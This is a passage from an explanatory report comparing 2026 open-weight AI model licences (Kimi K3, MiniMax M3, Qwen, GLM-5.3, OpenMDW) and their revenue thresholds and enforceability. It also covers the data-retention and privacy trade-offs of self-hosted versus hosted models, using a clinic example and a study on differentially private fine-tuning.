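The Kimi column relies heavily on K3 because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more post-training. The two models therefore share pre-training data. NVIDIA's *Kimi K3*, a model card written for its own catalogue, lists the size, collection and labelling of that data as "undisclosed". NVIDIA worked from Moonshot's card, so a careful checker would also search K3's technical report.

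A licence that mentions training code doesn't show that the release includes any. K3's licence defines the "software" it covers as including "inference and training code", but this only sets the terms for whatever Moonshot chooses to publish. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that the company released parts of its infrastructure: fast routines for one step of the calculation, a library for communication between chips, and tools for running AI agents. These are useful to engineers, but nobody could reproduce K3's training with them.

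The code for running the model is complete enough for other companies to work with. TechNode reports that Huawei has announced support for the model on its own chips. The instructions in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* require users of the Transformers library to switch on a setting that lets the library execute code from Moonshot's repository. An organisation with sensitive records should read that code before enabling the setting.

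Kimi K3.1 Pro cannot be Open Source AI in the G7's sense without its training code. Its custom licence determines whether it is Open Weights AI or Weights Available AI. K3's licence restricts some commercial uses, which put K3 in the lowest tier, Weights Available AI. K3.1 Pro belongs there too if Moonshot kept those restrictions.

### Catching a misleading label

The Kimi family shows how labels can stop matching what a release contains. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* calls K3 open-source. K3's restricted licence (step 2 of the inventory) is enough to reject that label, and its undisclosed training data (step 4) is a second reason.

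Sometimes the contradiction is on a single page. Moonshot calls Kimi K2.5 "open-source" on its model card, but the licence field above that sentence is set to "other" and names a modified MIT licence. Because the MIT licence is a standard open source licence, a hurried reader could easily overlook the word "modified".

A release can also be labelled before there is anything to check. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) said on 24 October 2026 that the weights would arrive "under an open license", but they arrived in November under the custom one. Until the licence file is public, the correct entry for the licence is "not yet published", whatever the press or the developer has promised.

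Some labels fit one part of a release but not the model. The Decoder describes Moonshot as "open-sourcing" parts of its infrastructure. Even if that label is accurate for a code library, it doesn't make the model open source, so the library and the weights need separate lines in the inventory.

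## Reading the licence: what restricted terms take away

In 2026, more and more of the leading downloadable models come with a licence that only their own developer uses. Most of these licences start from the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and add restrictions. The restrictions vary so much that the G7's lowest tier, Weights Available AI, includes both a model that no business may use without written permission and one whose only extra condition affects companies with revenue above 10 billion dollars.

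### The turn to custom terms

In 2025 the trend shifted towards more permissive licences. DeepSeek replaced its custom licence with MIT when it released R1, and many other Chinese developers then chose MIT or Apache 2.0 (Brand and Lambert, 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#24)*). Moonshot AI used MIT for Kimi K2 in July 2025 but added one paragraph, quoted by Willison, whose only requirement was that very large products display the model's name.

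The reversal started in April 2026 with MiniMax, another Chinese developer. According to *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, the licence for MiniMax M2.7 banned all commercial use without prior written authorisation. MiniMax loosened this restriction two months later for M3. In July, Moonshot published K3 with a new condition for companies that sell access to models. In August, Alibaba released the weights of its largest model, Qwen3.8-Max, under custom terms, and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) moved from MIT to a custom licence with GLM-5.3. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in November with its own licence file, so a company would need to check whether K3's terms still apply.

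The same developers still release smaller models under standard licences. Qwen3.8-27B is under Apache 2.0 (eWeek, *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0*, 2026), and GLM-5.3-Flash is under MIT. Only DeepSeek kept MIT for its flagship, V4-Pro. Huxiu lists Z.ai with DeepSeek as using MIT, which is right for GLM-5.3-Flash but not for the larger GLM-5.3, whose weights had come out two days before the article.

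Several Western developers have meanwhile adopted more permissive licences. Brand and Lambert note that Google and Meta have both switched to Apache 2.0, so the Llama terms discussed earlier apply to Meta's older models. Nvidia has replaced its custom licence with OpenMDW, which the Linux Foundation wrote with Amazon, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and others. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* explains that a developer can use this single licence for everything it publishes, and that it grants copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights. Users may change and redistribute the material without publishing their changes.

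Nvidia's promise of 28 May 2026 covers future releases in four model families. Older models in those families keep their old terms. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), a post on the licence's website, counts 48 groups of models released under OpenMDW by the end of August, 30 of them from Nvidia. The post also reports that the licence field for OpenSeek-Small-v1, a model from the Chinese institute BAAI, has at times named a different licence from the one in the licence file, so checking only the field can mislead.

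### Revenue thresholds and limits on hosting

Thresholds are easy to misread because several licences use the same figure, 20 million dollars, to measure something different each time. Moonshot AI's licence for K3 even uses it in two different senses. The strictest version is in the licence for Devstral 2, a coding model that Mistral released in December 2025. Willison quotes the clause, which withdraws every right from a company whose worldwide revenue passed 20 million dollars in the preceding month.

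| Clause | Whose revenue counts | Threshold | Consequence above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, selling model access | The company and its affiliates | $20 million in any 12 consecutive months | Companies that sell model access need a separate agreement |
| Kimi K3, display | The product or service using K3 | $20 million in a month | The product must show "Kimi K3" |
| MiniMax M3 | The products and services using M3 | $20 million in a year | MiniMax must authorise the use beforehand |
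| Devstral 2 | The whole company, worldwide | $20 million in the preceding month | No rights at all |
| Qwen3.8-Max | The company and its affiliates | $50 million in any 12 consecutive months | Sellers of model access or "AI work assistants" need a separate licence |
| GLM-5.3 | The company and its affiliates | $10 billion in any 12 consecutive months | Sellers of model access must pass Z.ai's security review |

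A threshold of 20 million dollars a month equals 240 million a year, so a product can be far below the threshold for K3's display rule while its owner is far above the one for selling access.

Some thresholds count users as well. K3's display rule also applies above 100 million monthly active users, whenever a company passes that number. An older MiniMax licence required companies above the same number to request a licence, but counted users only in the month before the model's release. On that wording, a company that passed the limit later didn't have to request one.

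None of these licences bans hosting for others outright, but three attach a condition to "Model as a Service", which Moonshot defines as giving third parties access to run or fine-tune a language model with "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". A company that lets customers send their own prompts to K3 through a programming interface clearly meets this definition. Moonshot excludes finished products in which the model only powers particular features, and businesses like OpenRouter that merely pass requests to other hosts.

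Alibaba's newest terms are stricter. Qwen's Community License 1.0, released in late August with an experimental model called Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, requires some businesses to get a separate licence before using the model commercially, whatever their revenue. This applies to anyone who runs a Model as a Service business or sells an "AI Work Assistant", meaning a standalone product mainly for coding or office work. The licence's two examples of such assistants, Qoder and QwenWork, are both Alibaba products. The licence exempts single-purpose tools such as translators, assistants for other fields such as shopping, and assistants that are one feature of a larger product.

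A schoolbook publisher could sell a translation tool built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next without asking permission. Two people selling a coding assistant built on the same model would need Alibaba's permission before their first sale. With Qwen3.8-Max, they would not need it until their business had grown to 50 million dollars.

### Names, rivals, countries and forbidden uses

Attribution clauses are easy to follow, but a company that sells software under its customers' brands may find them awkward. K3's clause applies only to very large products and requires them to show the name prominently in the user interface. MiniMax's licence for M3 requires every commercial product, however small, to display "Built with MiniMax M3", though the words can appear on an about page or in the product's documentation. A company below the revenue threshold must also send MiniMax a one-time notice.

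A ban on training rival models can be more restrictive. The older MiniMax licence forbade using the model, or anything it produced, to improve any other large language model. That would stop a bank from distilling the model, which means using its answers to train a smaller one that is cheaper to run. Neither K3's licence nor M3's contains such a ban, but Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for companies, lists it among the clauses to look for.

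The licence for MiniMax's video model H3 excludes the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. According to Huxiu, MiniMax says it excluded the United States because Hollywood studios are suing it over copyright, and the other places because their rules are still changing. Organisations there can apply individually if they promise to take compliance measures. The restriction may also affect people who never download the model. Atlas Cloud, which sells hosted access to H3, points to a clause that extends the exclusion to the videos H3 makes. On that reading, a Korean advertising agency couldn't avoid the restriction by having a studio in Singapore run the model for it.

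Lists of forbidden uses differ even between otherwise similar licences. M3's list has five entries: illegal content, "any military purpose", harm to minors, false information spread with intent to harm, and discrimination or hate speech. Users must also agree not to let others do these things, so a company that builds a public chatbot on M3 takes on some responsibility for how its customers use it. K3's licence only requires users to comply with the law. A defence supplier could use K3 for military work where its own law allows, but it could not use M3 even for routine military tasks such as translating maintenance manuals.

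### Termination and derivatives

A termination clause can end a company's right to use a model it already relies on. Devstral 2's revenue threshold can have the same effect. A company may build a product on the model for a year, exceed the threshold in one month, and lose its rights in the next. K3's licence has no termination clause and no clause that would let Moonshot change the terms for copies already downloaded. Like the MIT licence, it also lacks the word "irrevocable", which Apache 2.0 contains, so its grant of rights is a little weaker than Apache's.

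OpenMDW is permissive, but it has a termination clause. Users lose their rights if they bring or join a lawsuit alleging that the published material infringes a patent or copyright. Some standard open source licences have similar clauses, but these usually cover only patents. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that including copyright may go too far for some programmers, who think model developers misused their code as training data. A publisher of novels or newspapers that uses an OpenMDW model could have to give up either the model or a claim against its maker.

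Most custom terms also apply to whatever people make from the model. The conditions in K3's and M3's licences cover "derivative works", and Devstral 2's clause applies to modified versions even when a third party supplies them. Suppose the schoolbook publisher fine-tunes K3 for its minority language and gives the result to a large cloud company. The publisher has met every condition that applies to it, but the cloud company still needs an agreement with Moonshot. Anyone who downloads a fine-tuned model therefore needs to read the base model's licence as well.

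K3's licence doesn't define "derivatives". Chae and colleagues point out that the term could cover fine-tuned versions, a model's outputs, and other models distilled from those outputs. A fine-tuned copy of K3 is almost certainly included. The status of a small model trained only on K3's answers is less clear, because it contains none of K3's weights, and a company planning one would be wise to get Moonshot's view in writing.

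### The Kimi clause for three firms

A company needs an agreement for K3 only if it or an affiliate runs a Model as a Service business and the group's total revenue passes the threshold. That total includes revenue unrelated to K3.

A start-up with revenue of 19 million dollars a year, all from selling access to K3, would meet the first test but not the second, so it could use the model without an agreement. Its monthly revenue would average about 1.6 million dollars, well below the level at which it must display the name. But growth of a little over 5 per cent would take it past the threshold for needing an agreement. Because any 12 consecutive months count, it would have to check the running total every month, not just at the end of its financial year. A parent company with 2 million dollars of revenue could push it over the threshold immediately.

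The second firm is a cloud company with revenue of 10 billion dollars that has never sold model access. It meets both tests on the day it opens a K3 service, even if the service earns only 50,000 dollars in its first month, because its group revenue is 500 times the threshold. Huxiu uses almost the same pair of companies to show that the clause depends on a firm's kind of business and overall size. A manager who assumed that only K3 revenue counted would wrongly think the company could earn 20 million dollars from K3 before reaching the threshold.

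The clause also covers more than most summaries suggest. It requires an agreement before using K3 "for any commercial purpose", and any Model as a Service business meets the first test, whichever models it offers. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, describes the clause more narrowly, as a condition on reselling K3 as a cloud service. If the cloud company hosted only DeepSeek's models for its customers and put K3 inside its own photo-editing app, it would still need Moonshot's agreement. So would a supermarket chain that used K3 commercially and had a sister company selling model access, if the sister company counts as an "affiliate", which the licence doesn't define.

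The third firm is an insurer whose staff use K3 to summarise claims. Moonshot exempts internal use from both the agreement and the display rule, whatever the firm's size, and the cloud company could rely on the same exemption for its own staff. Use is internal only if neither the model nor its outputs reach third parties, so the insurer would lose the exemption if it started sending customers letters written by K3. It would still need no agreement as long as nobody in its group sells model access. The display rule might apply if the insurance product brings in more than 20 million dollars a month, but it is unclear whether a program that drafts letters is used "for" that product.

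The three firms would get different answers from other licences:

| Firm | Kimi K3 | MiniMax M3 | GLM-5.3 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells model access, $19 million a year | No agreement | Label and one-time notice | No review | Separate licence |
| Cloud company, $10 billion a year, starting to host | Separate agreement | Label and notice, then authorisation once its M3 products earn over $20 million a year | No review at exactly $10 billion, review above it | Separate licence |
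| No hosting business, internal use only | No agreement | Unclear | No review | No separate licence |

M3's entry for internal use is unclear because the licence does not exempt it. MiniMax grants rights for non-commercial purposes and defines commercial use as anything "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation". An insurer that uses M3 to cut its costs is seeking a commercial advantage, yet the conditions mention only products and services. Huxiu reports that some developers find the definition vague, and it is vague about internal use. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, all three rows would read "no conditions", apart from the MIT licence's requirement to keep the copyright notice with copies.

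### The same model through a cloud host

A company that uses K3 on someone else's servers does not receive a copy of the weights. Its rights come from its contract with the host, and the host can set terms that are not in the developer's licence.

Databricks, which sells cloud software for data and AI, publishes separate terms for the Kimi models it offers. Customers may not use the models or their outputs to build, train, distil or improve any product or AI system that competes with Kimi, and they must leave notices and attributions in place. Databricks can suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably suspects a breach. Moonshot's licence for K3 contains neither the ban on building competing products or systems nor the power to suspend.

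The bank that wants to distil K3 into a small model is therefore freer with the downloaded weights than with Databricks. If it uses Databricks, it has to work out whether its small model "competes with" Kimi, a phrase the terms don't define. On the other hand, Moonshot's licence waives the display rule and the separate agreement for anyone who uses K3 through a certified partner. The maker of a very large product might avoid a duty by using such a host, but take on another under the host's contract.

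Hosted terms can be stricter or looser than the licence on the weights. NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M3* page offers a trial of M3 for non-commercial use only, although MiniMax allows small businesses to sell products built on it. For H3, the hosted terms are looser. Atlas Cloud says MiniMax's interface is available worldwide, with no revenue ceiling or attribution requirement, while the download excludes four markets. Atlas Cloud profits when people choose hosted access, but it quotes MiniMax directly on worldwide availability.

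Legal liability can also shift to the user. Cooley notes that many hosted services include an indemnity, a promise to cover the customer's losses if, for example, an output infringes someone's copyright. Someone who runs the weights usually gets no such promise. K3's licence disclaims all liability for the model and its output, and according to Atlas Cloud, H3's licence requires the user to indemnify MiniMax.

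### Whether the terms bind

A developer can enforce a licence under copyright law or contract law. Copyright law requires people to have permission to copy a protected work, so anyone who ignores the conditions on that permission infringes, even if they never agreed to them. Under contract law, the developer has to show that the user accepted the terms. Both approaches have weaknesses when applied to a file of weights.

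Copyright protects works by human authors, but a training algorithm sets a model's weights. Chae and colleagues conclude that weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright, though no court has settled the question. Michael Dolan, who leads legal work at the Linux Foundation, agrees, telling TechTarget that a weights file is "basically data". If they are right, running K3 in breach of its licence conditions wouldn't infringe copyright in the weights. It might still infringe copyright in the accompanying code, which courts do protect, unless the user runs the weights with another program.

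The doubt about copyright also affects permissive licences, because MIT and Apache 2.0 were written for software. Interconnects AI, the newsletter that Brand and Lambert write for, argues that only OpenMDW really covers weights, but Fontana considers permissive licences fairly easy to apply to models and sees no compelling reason to prefer OpenMDW to Apache 2.0. His view seems more practical for users, because a developer that publishes weights under Apache 2.0 has given everyone permission to use them freely and would struggle to object when people do. The doubt matters much more when a developer wants to stop someone from using the weights.

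The developer must then rely on contract law, which requires some form of assent. Chae and colleagues report that American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble*, which they cite, a court refused to hold a shopper to terms linked at the foot of a bookseller's pages because he had no adequate notice of them. Some developers try to get around this. The 2024 Qwen licence, for example, treats using or distributing any part of the model as acceptance (ScanCode LicenseDB, *Qwen License Agreement 2024*). That helps little against someone who got the weights from another site and never saw the licence. Making people click to accept before downloading, as the Apertus team does, gives better evidence of assent.

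Acceptable use policies are weaker still if the developer leaves them outside the licence. MiniMax lists M3's forbidden uses in an appendix to the licence, and its older licence incorporated a separate policy by reference. Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen has neither kind of link to the Apache-licensed models, and the Apache text weakens the policy further. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights, as Chae and colleagues note. It also lists every condition for redistribution and doesn't require acceptance. Someone who downloaded Qwen3.8-27B could reasonably treat the Apache text as the whole agreement, although a cautious company would still read the policy.

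Developers are in a stronger position against the large companies that these terms mainly target. A cloud company advertises the models it hosts, so Moonshot can easily discover that it is offering one of Moonshot's. The cloud company's lawyers also know the licence exists, so it can't easily claim that it had no notice of the terms. Such companies also have reasons to negotiate that have little to do with legal risk. Huxiu, citing Reuters, reports that the cloud company DigitalOcean has a commercial agreement with Moonshot that includes help with deployment and early access to the next generation of models. Microsoft, Amazon and Google were in early talks about K3 in August, with Moonshot seeking up to 30 per cent of the related revenue. These talks suggest that large companies would rather pay than test the clause in court, but they don't prove that it would survive a lawsuit.

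A business choosing a model should therefore assume that the licence terms are binding. Even if it could win a copyright argument against them, the litigation could take years, and the business would need a stable product in the meantime.

### Why developers restrict, and what critics reply

Developers restrict their licences mainly for commercial reasons. Training a leading model is very expensive, and companies such as Together AI and Fireworks can download the model and sell access without having paid for the training. Huxiu compares the new licences to those of MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp, software companies that changed their terms from 2018 onwards because cloud companies were hosting their free products for profit. Alibaba's "AI Work Assistant" clause has a second commercial purpose, to stop rivals from using its best weights to compete with Qoder.

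Critics disagree about whether the thresholds are fair. Interconnected calls K3's 20-million-dollar threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. In China, though, the clause mostly affects giants such as Alibaba Cloud and Baidu. SiliconFlow, the country's largest independent seller of model access, had revenue of only about 7.7 million dollars in 2025, according to Huxiu. Qwen3.8-Max's clause covers only sellers of model access and AI work assistants, so a furniture retailer could pass the 50-million-dollar threshold and owe Alibaba nothing. eWeek's warning that any truly successful company using the model will eventually have to pay is therefore too broad.

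Z.ai's condition is about security. GLM-5.3 is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how the company held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with outside partners. The licence is an odd safeguard because it makes only the largest cloud companies pass a review, and criminals can download the weights like anyone else. A review could still help if it led those companies, which might serve many users, to watch for misuse.

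Another complaint is that the terms are unclear. Brand and Lambert point out that GLM-5.3's licence leaves "affiliates" undefined in English, while the Chinese version uses a term that Chinese law does define. A company with a 30 per cent stake in a cloud business may not know whether the restriction covers it. Z.ai also decides what its security review involves, though it must do so "reasonably". noze's *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by an Italian technology firm, argues that the threshold is so high that the licence works like MIT for any ordinary European company, which need only record the clause in a compliance register. noze is right about GLM-5.3 for such a company, but the same reasoning fails for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose condition can apply to a start-up.

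Fontana objects to custom licences in general, because companies don't know them and their restrictions are hard to interpret. Each new licence requires another legal review, and when a comparable model is available under MIT, avoiding that review may be reason enough to choose the MIT-licensed one.

DeepSeek shows that a developer can look for revenue elsewhere. On 13 August 2026 it released new V4-Pro weights under MIT and the same day raised the peak price for output on its own hosted service from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens. In leaked notes from an investor meeting, its founder Liang Wenfeng argued that other hosts could not match its running costs. If so, free weights pose little threat to its own sales. But Huxiu notes that the price rise also gives rival hosts more room to profit, and the MIT licence does not require them to share that profit with DeepSeek.

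## Privacy: who sees the prompts and the fine-tuning data

The privacy of prompts sent to an open-weight model depends on where the model runs. Because the weights of gpt-oss-120b are open, anyone can download it and run it on a machine that no other company can reach. If they use it through a hosting company instead, that company receives every prompt.

### One letter, four set-ups

Suppose a clinic wants a summary of a letter about a patient's HIV test. It could run a model on its own hardware or on rented cloud servers, use a provider that hosts downloadable models and lets customers tune them (gray-box access), or send the letter to a black-box service.

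| Set-up | Who could read the letter | What remains afterwards | What prevents misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own hardware | The clinic's staff, and anyone who breaks in | Only what the clinic logs | Mostly technology: no outside company receives the letter |
| Rented servers | Also the cloud company, if it looked inside the machine | What the clinic saves on the rented disks | Technology in transit and on disk, contract and law during the calculation |
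| Hosted downloadable model | The host, but not necessarily the developer | Anything from usage records to full prompts | Mostly contract |
| Black-box service | The developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | Often about 30 days of prompts and answers | Mostly contract |

If the clinic runs the model on its own hardware, it doesn't depend on anyone else's promise. Disconnecting the machine from the internet also stops faulty or malicious software from sending the letter out. The remaining dangers are inside the clinic, such as a stolen password or a forgotten log file. Cooley points out that an organisation that hosts its own model is responsible for access controls, monitoring, security fixes and complying with breach-notification rules, without the help a host's terms might have given. A clinic with one part-time technician may handle these tasks worse than a large provider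 would.

On rented servers, the clinic installs the weights and decides what to log. It can encrypt the letter on its way to the server and on the disk. But ordinary chips process the letter unencrypted, so someone with full control of the physical machine could in principle copy it from memory. The cloud company has little reason to do so, and its contract and the law forbid it.

A company that hosts a model always receives the prompts, but an independent host can keep them from the model's developer. DigitalOcean states that it never sends customers' data to the creator of a model it hosts, whereas anyone who uses DeepSeek's own interface accepts DeepSeek's retention and training policies. A clinic that likes DeepSeek's model but not its data policy can therefore use the model through another host, which it could not do if the weights were closed.

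Hosts differ in what they keep. For open models, Fireworks AI holds prompts and answers only in volatile memory, usually for the length of the request and for several minutes if caching is on. Exceptions include an interface that stores conversations. Together AI's documentation is inconsistent about its default. One version of its settings guide lists prompt storage as "on by default", while its *Privacy and security* document lists it as off for new organisations. The clinic's administrator should check the setting before anyone sends a letter.

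Fine-tuning exposes more data than prompting does. According to Together AI's *Zero data retention*, the host keeps files uploaded for fine-tuning even when zero retention is switched on. If the clinic tunes a model there on 5,000 old letters, the host stores all of them, while a letter sent as a prompt may disappear within minutes.

### What the black-box providers keep

The two largest American developers don't train on business customers' data without permission, but they keep some of it, mainly to detect misuse. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company keeps logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or someone may come to harm. Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero retention.

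Zero retention has exceptions too. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child abuse. It can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models, with written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read flagged content. Zero retention does not cover fine-tuning jobs or uploaded files, which OpenAI stores until the customer deletes them.

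Where a provider stores and processes text also matters. In Europe, approved customers can have OpenAI store and process their text in the region. In Canada or Japan, the company promises only regional storage, so it may process the text elsewhere. An American clinic would also need a business associate agreement, the contract US health privacy law requires before another company handles patient records. OpenAI's agreement does not cover live web search.

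Anthropic's data-retention terms depend on the model. Since 9 June 2026 it has kept prompts and answers from its most capable models, which now include Claude Fable 5.2, for at least 30 days, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. Claude Opus 5.5 is not on the list in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, so existing agreements still apply to it. Even under those agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful requests.

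Anthropic says it retains prompts because some attacks cannot be detected from a single request. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. By default, no employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and a log that they cannot alter records each access.

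Many regulated businesses objected, and both developers responded with systems that monitor for misuse while the customer keeps the stored text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August. Software looks for patterns across a customer's requests and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of a problem. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, where the records can stay in the customer's cloud account and warnings go to the customer's staff. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for internal applications, but Anthropic may change or withdraw that option.

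According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic considers the new protection equivalent to zero retention. That is roughly right about who holds the records but less so about whether any exist, because a monitoring system needs a store of past conversations, even if the customer owns the disk. Under zero retention, there is no such store for a thief or a court to obtain.

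### When a court overrode the deletion policy

A court can order a company to keep data that its retention policy says it will delete. On 13 May 2025, in a copyright case brought by news organisations, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or privacy laws might require it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts retaining all ChatGPT user data*, it covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and any business using the programming interface without a zero-retention agreement.

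The duty to save new logs lasted about five months. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, reported that Wang lifted it on 9 October, but that logs already saved would remain accessible. OpenAI also had to keep data from flagged accounts.

In January 2026 a district judge upheld orders that OpenAI hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to the news organisations suing it. OpenAI had offered to search the conversations and produce only those involving the organisations' work. The court wanted the full sample because even unrelated conversations might bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. *When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) explains that the judge thought three safeguards were enough: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI holds, the company would remove identifying details,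 and a protective order limited what the parties could do with the data. He also noted that users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily.

Under a zero-retention agreement, these orders would not have affected the clinic's letter, because OpenAI would have had no copy to preserve. Without such an agreement, OpenAI could have had to keep the letter because of a dispute unrelated to the clinic or the patient. A court can also order a self-hosting clinic to produce its logs, but the clinic would know about the demand and could contest it.

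ChatGPT users have less protection than businesses with negotiated contracts. In September 2026, two users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside companies review conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. No court has ruled on the allegation. If a receptionist pasted the letter into a personal ChatGPT account, any terms the clinic had negotiated would not apply.

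### Are hosted models private enough?

A hosted model may still be the safer choice, given how the clinic would realistically run its own machine. The clinic probably already keeps its email and backups on another company's servers, and a provider with hundreds of security engineers is harder to break into than a computer in a cupboard. Zero retention removes the provider's stored copy, and a contract gives the clinic someone to sue.

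Confidential computing strengthens this reply by replacing part of the promise not to look with a technical barrier. The chip runs the model in an encrypted area of memory that even the server's owner cannot read. It also signs a statement identifying the program it is running, which the clinic's software can check before sending the letter. The letter is then readable only inside the encrypted area.

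The clinic still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around this kind of hardware protection. The clinic also has to know what the approved program does, because a program that writes every prompt to a log will do so inside the protected area too. Open weights and code help again here, because a clinic that installs the model on rented servers itself can inspect the program that the chip identifies. With a closed model, the signed statement may identify a program that only the provider has read, unless the provider publishes it or lets an auditor examine it.

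Agrawal and Mayer accept that such technology can support a host's promises but still reject hosted models for federated learning. That is too strict as a general rule for a clinic working on its own. If the clinic would let the same provider hold its email, a zero-retention contract is probably good enough for most letters. The exception is a clinic that has promised patients that no other company will receive their records. It breaks that promise when the provider receives a letter, however soon the provider deletes it, and the clinic cannot observe the deletion.

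A provider can also change its terms after the clinic has come to rely on them, as Anthropic's zero-retention customers found in June 2026 when they wanted the newest models. A clinic with its own copy of the weights decides for itself what data to keep.

### Private fine-tuning on open and closed models

A model tuned on confidential records may also reveal them in its answers. Hanke, Blanchard and colleagues (2024), in *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations*, compared ways of using differential privacy to limit this risk in open and closed models.

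Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what a method produces. A method A meets the limit if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set R of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ R] + δ,

where a smaller ε, the "privacy budget", means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure.

For open models, Hanke and colleagues tested three methods that change the training itself. Each limits how much a single record can change the trained parameters, then adds random noise. One method trains all the weights or only the last few layers, another trains LoRA adapters, and the third trains a small set of numbers that acts as a prompt.

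Users can't train a closed model this way without access to its internals, so the four methods for closed models rely on written prompts. In DP-ICL, for instance, the clinic would split its records into about 100 groups and put examples from each group into a separate prompt. The model answers every question once per prompt, and the method releases a noisy version of the majority answer. The person asking learns little about any one record, but the provider receives the records themselves, and the clinic pays for about 100 answers to each question.

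Three of the four closed-model methods reveal large parts of the training records to the provider. The fourth, DP-OPT, avoids this by first generating the prompt with a local open model. Hanke and colleagues object that an organisation with a capable local model could tune that model instead, without involving the provider. All four methods also reveal every later question to the provider, because they use differential privacy to protect only the training records.

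The open models were also more accurate on average. These are some of the results for four tasks in which the model had to classify short texts:

| Method and model | Access | Average accuracy | Training plus 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private LoRA, Vicuna 7B | Open | 90.3% | $14.58 |
| Private LoRA, RoBERTa Large | Open | 89.3% | $3.85 |
| PromptPATE, Claude 2.1 | Closed | 84.5% | $53.60 |
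| DP-OPT, GPT-3 Davinci | Closed | 81.4% | $8.10 |
| DP-ICL, GPT-4 Turbo | Closed | 68.2% | $138.00 |

The privacy budget was ε = 8, except for PromptPATE, which stopped improving at about ε = 0.3. The costs are for one of the four tasks, judging whether a text is positive or negative. RoBERTa Large has 355 million parameters, about 1/500 as many as GPT-3 Davinci.

The gap was wider for summarising conversations, which is closer to the clinic's job. BART-Large, a small open model, scored 39.1 on a measure of overlap with a reference summary and cost $3.59 in total. GPT-4 Turbo with DP-ICL scored 33.4 and cost $3,419.42.

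Some of the difference comes from the providers' interfaces, not the models. On the positive-or-negative task, GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.9 per cent, against 96.0 for the best open model. Its average fell sharply because it scored only 16.2 per cent on sorting questions into six types. OpenAI's interface showed only the 20 most likely next fragments of text, and the correct label was sometimes not among them. The method might have worked better with broader gray-box access.

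A clinic also shouldn't mistake a privacy budget of ε = 8 for a strong guarantee. At that budget, the formula allows one record to make a result almost 3,000 times more likely. At ε = 0.3, the factor is about 1.35. Real attacks usually achieve much less than the worst case, and Hanke and colleagues describe 8 as standard practice. They also tested smaller budgets, and the open models still did better on most tasks. For classification, though, they compared Vicuna, which has 7 billion parameters, with the smaller of the study's two GPT-3 models, which has an estimated 1.3 billion.

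The finding about who sees the data is less dated than the scores and prices. Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 Turbo are several generations old, so these percentages are a poor guide to choosing a model in late 2026. The cost estimates for open models assume rented cloud chips, whereas the strongest privacy claim assumes local ones. The study also left out the fine-tuning services that providers sell, which may well produce better results than prompts but require customers to upload their records. Under all the retention terms introduced since then, questions still reach the provider in readable form. Computing on encrypted questions would prevent this, but Hanke and colleagues judged it far from ready for models of that size.

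### What can still leak after self-hosting

A clinic that fine-tunes its own copy of gpt-oss-120b on patients' letters should restrict access to the tuned model, or to an adapter trained on the letters, as strictly as access to the letters themselves. Models sometimes repeat rare passages from their training data, so a receptionist might receive a name and diagnosis from a letter she has no right to open. Removing names and duplicate records before training reduces this risk, and differential privacy limits it further. Often the clinic can avoid the problem by leaving the letters out of training and having its software fetch the relevant one when a doctor asks about it, after checking that the doctor may see it.

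A model can reveal private information about a person without reproducing any of its training text. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a clinic fine-tuned a model only on letters to HIV patients, an attacker who learns that someone's letter was in the data also learns that the person has HIV. Differential privacy addresses this risk directly by limiting how much the presence of any one record can change the trained model.

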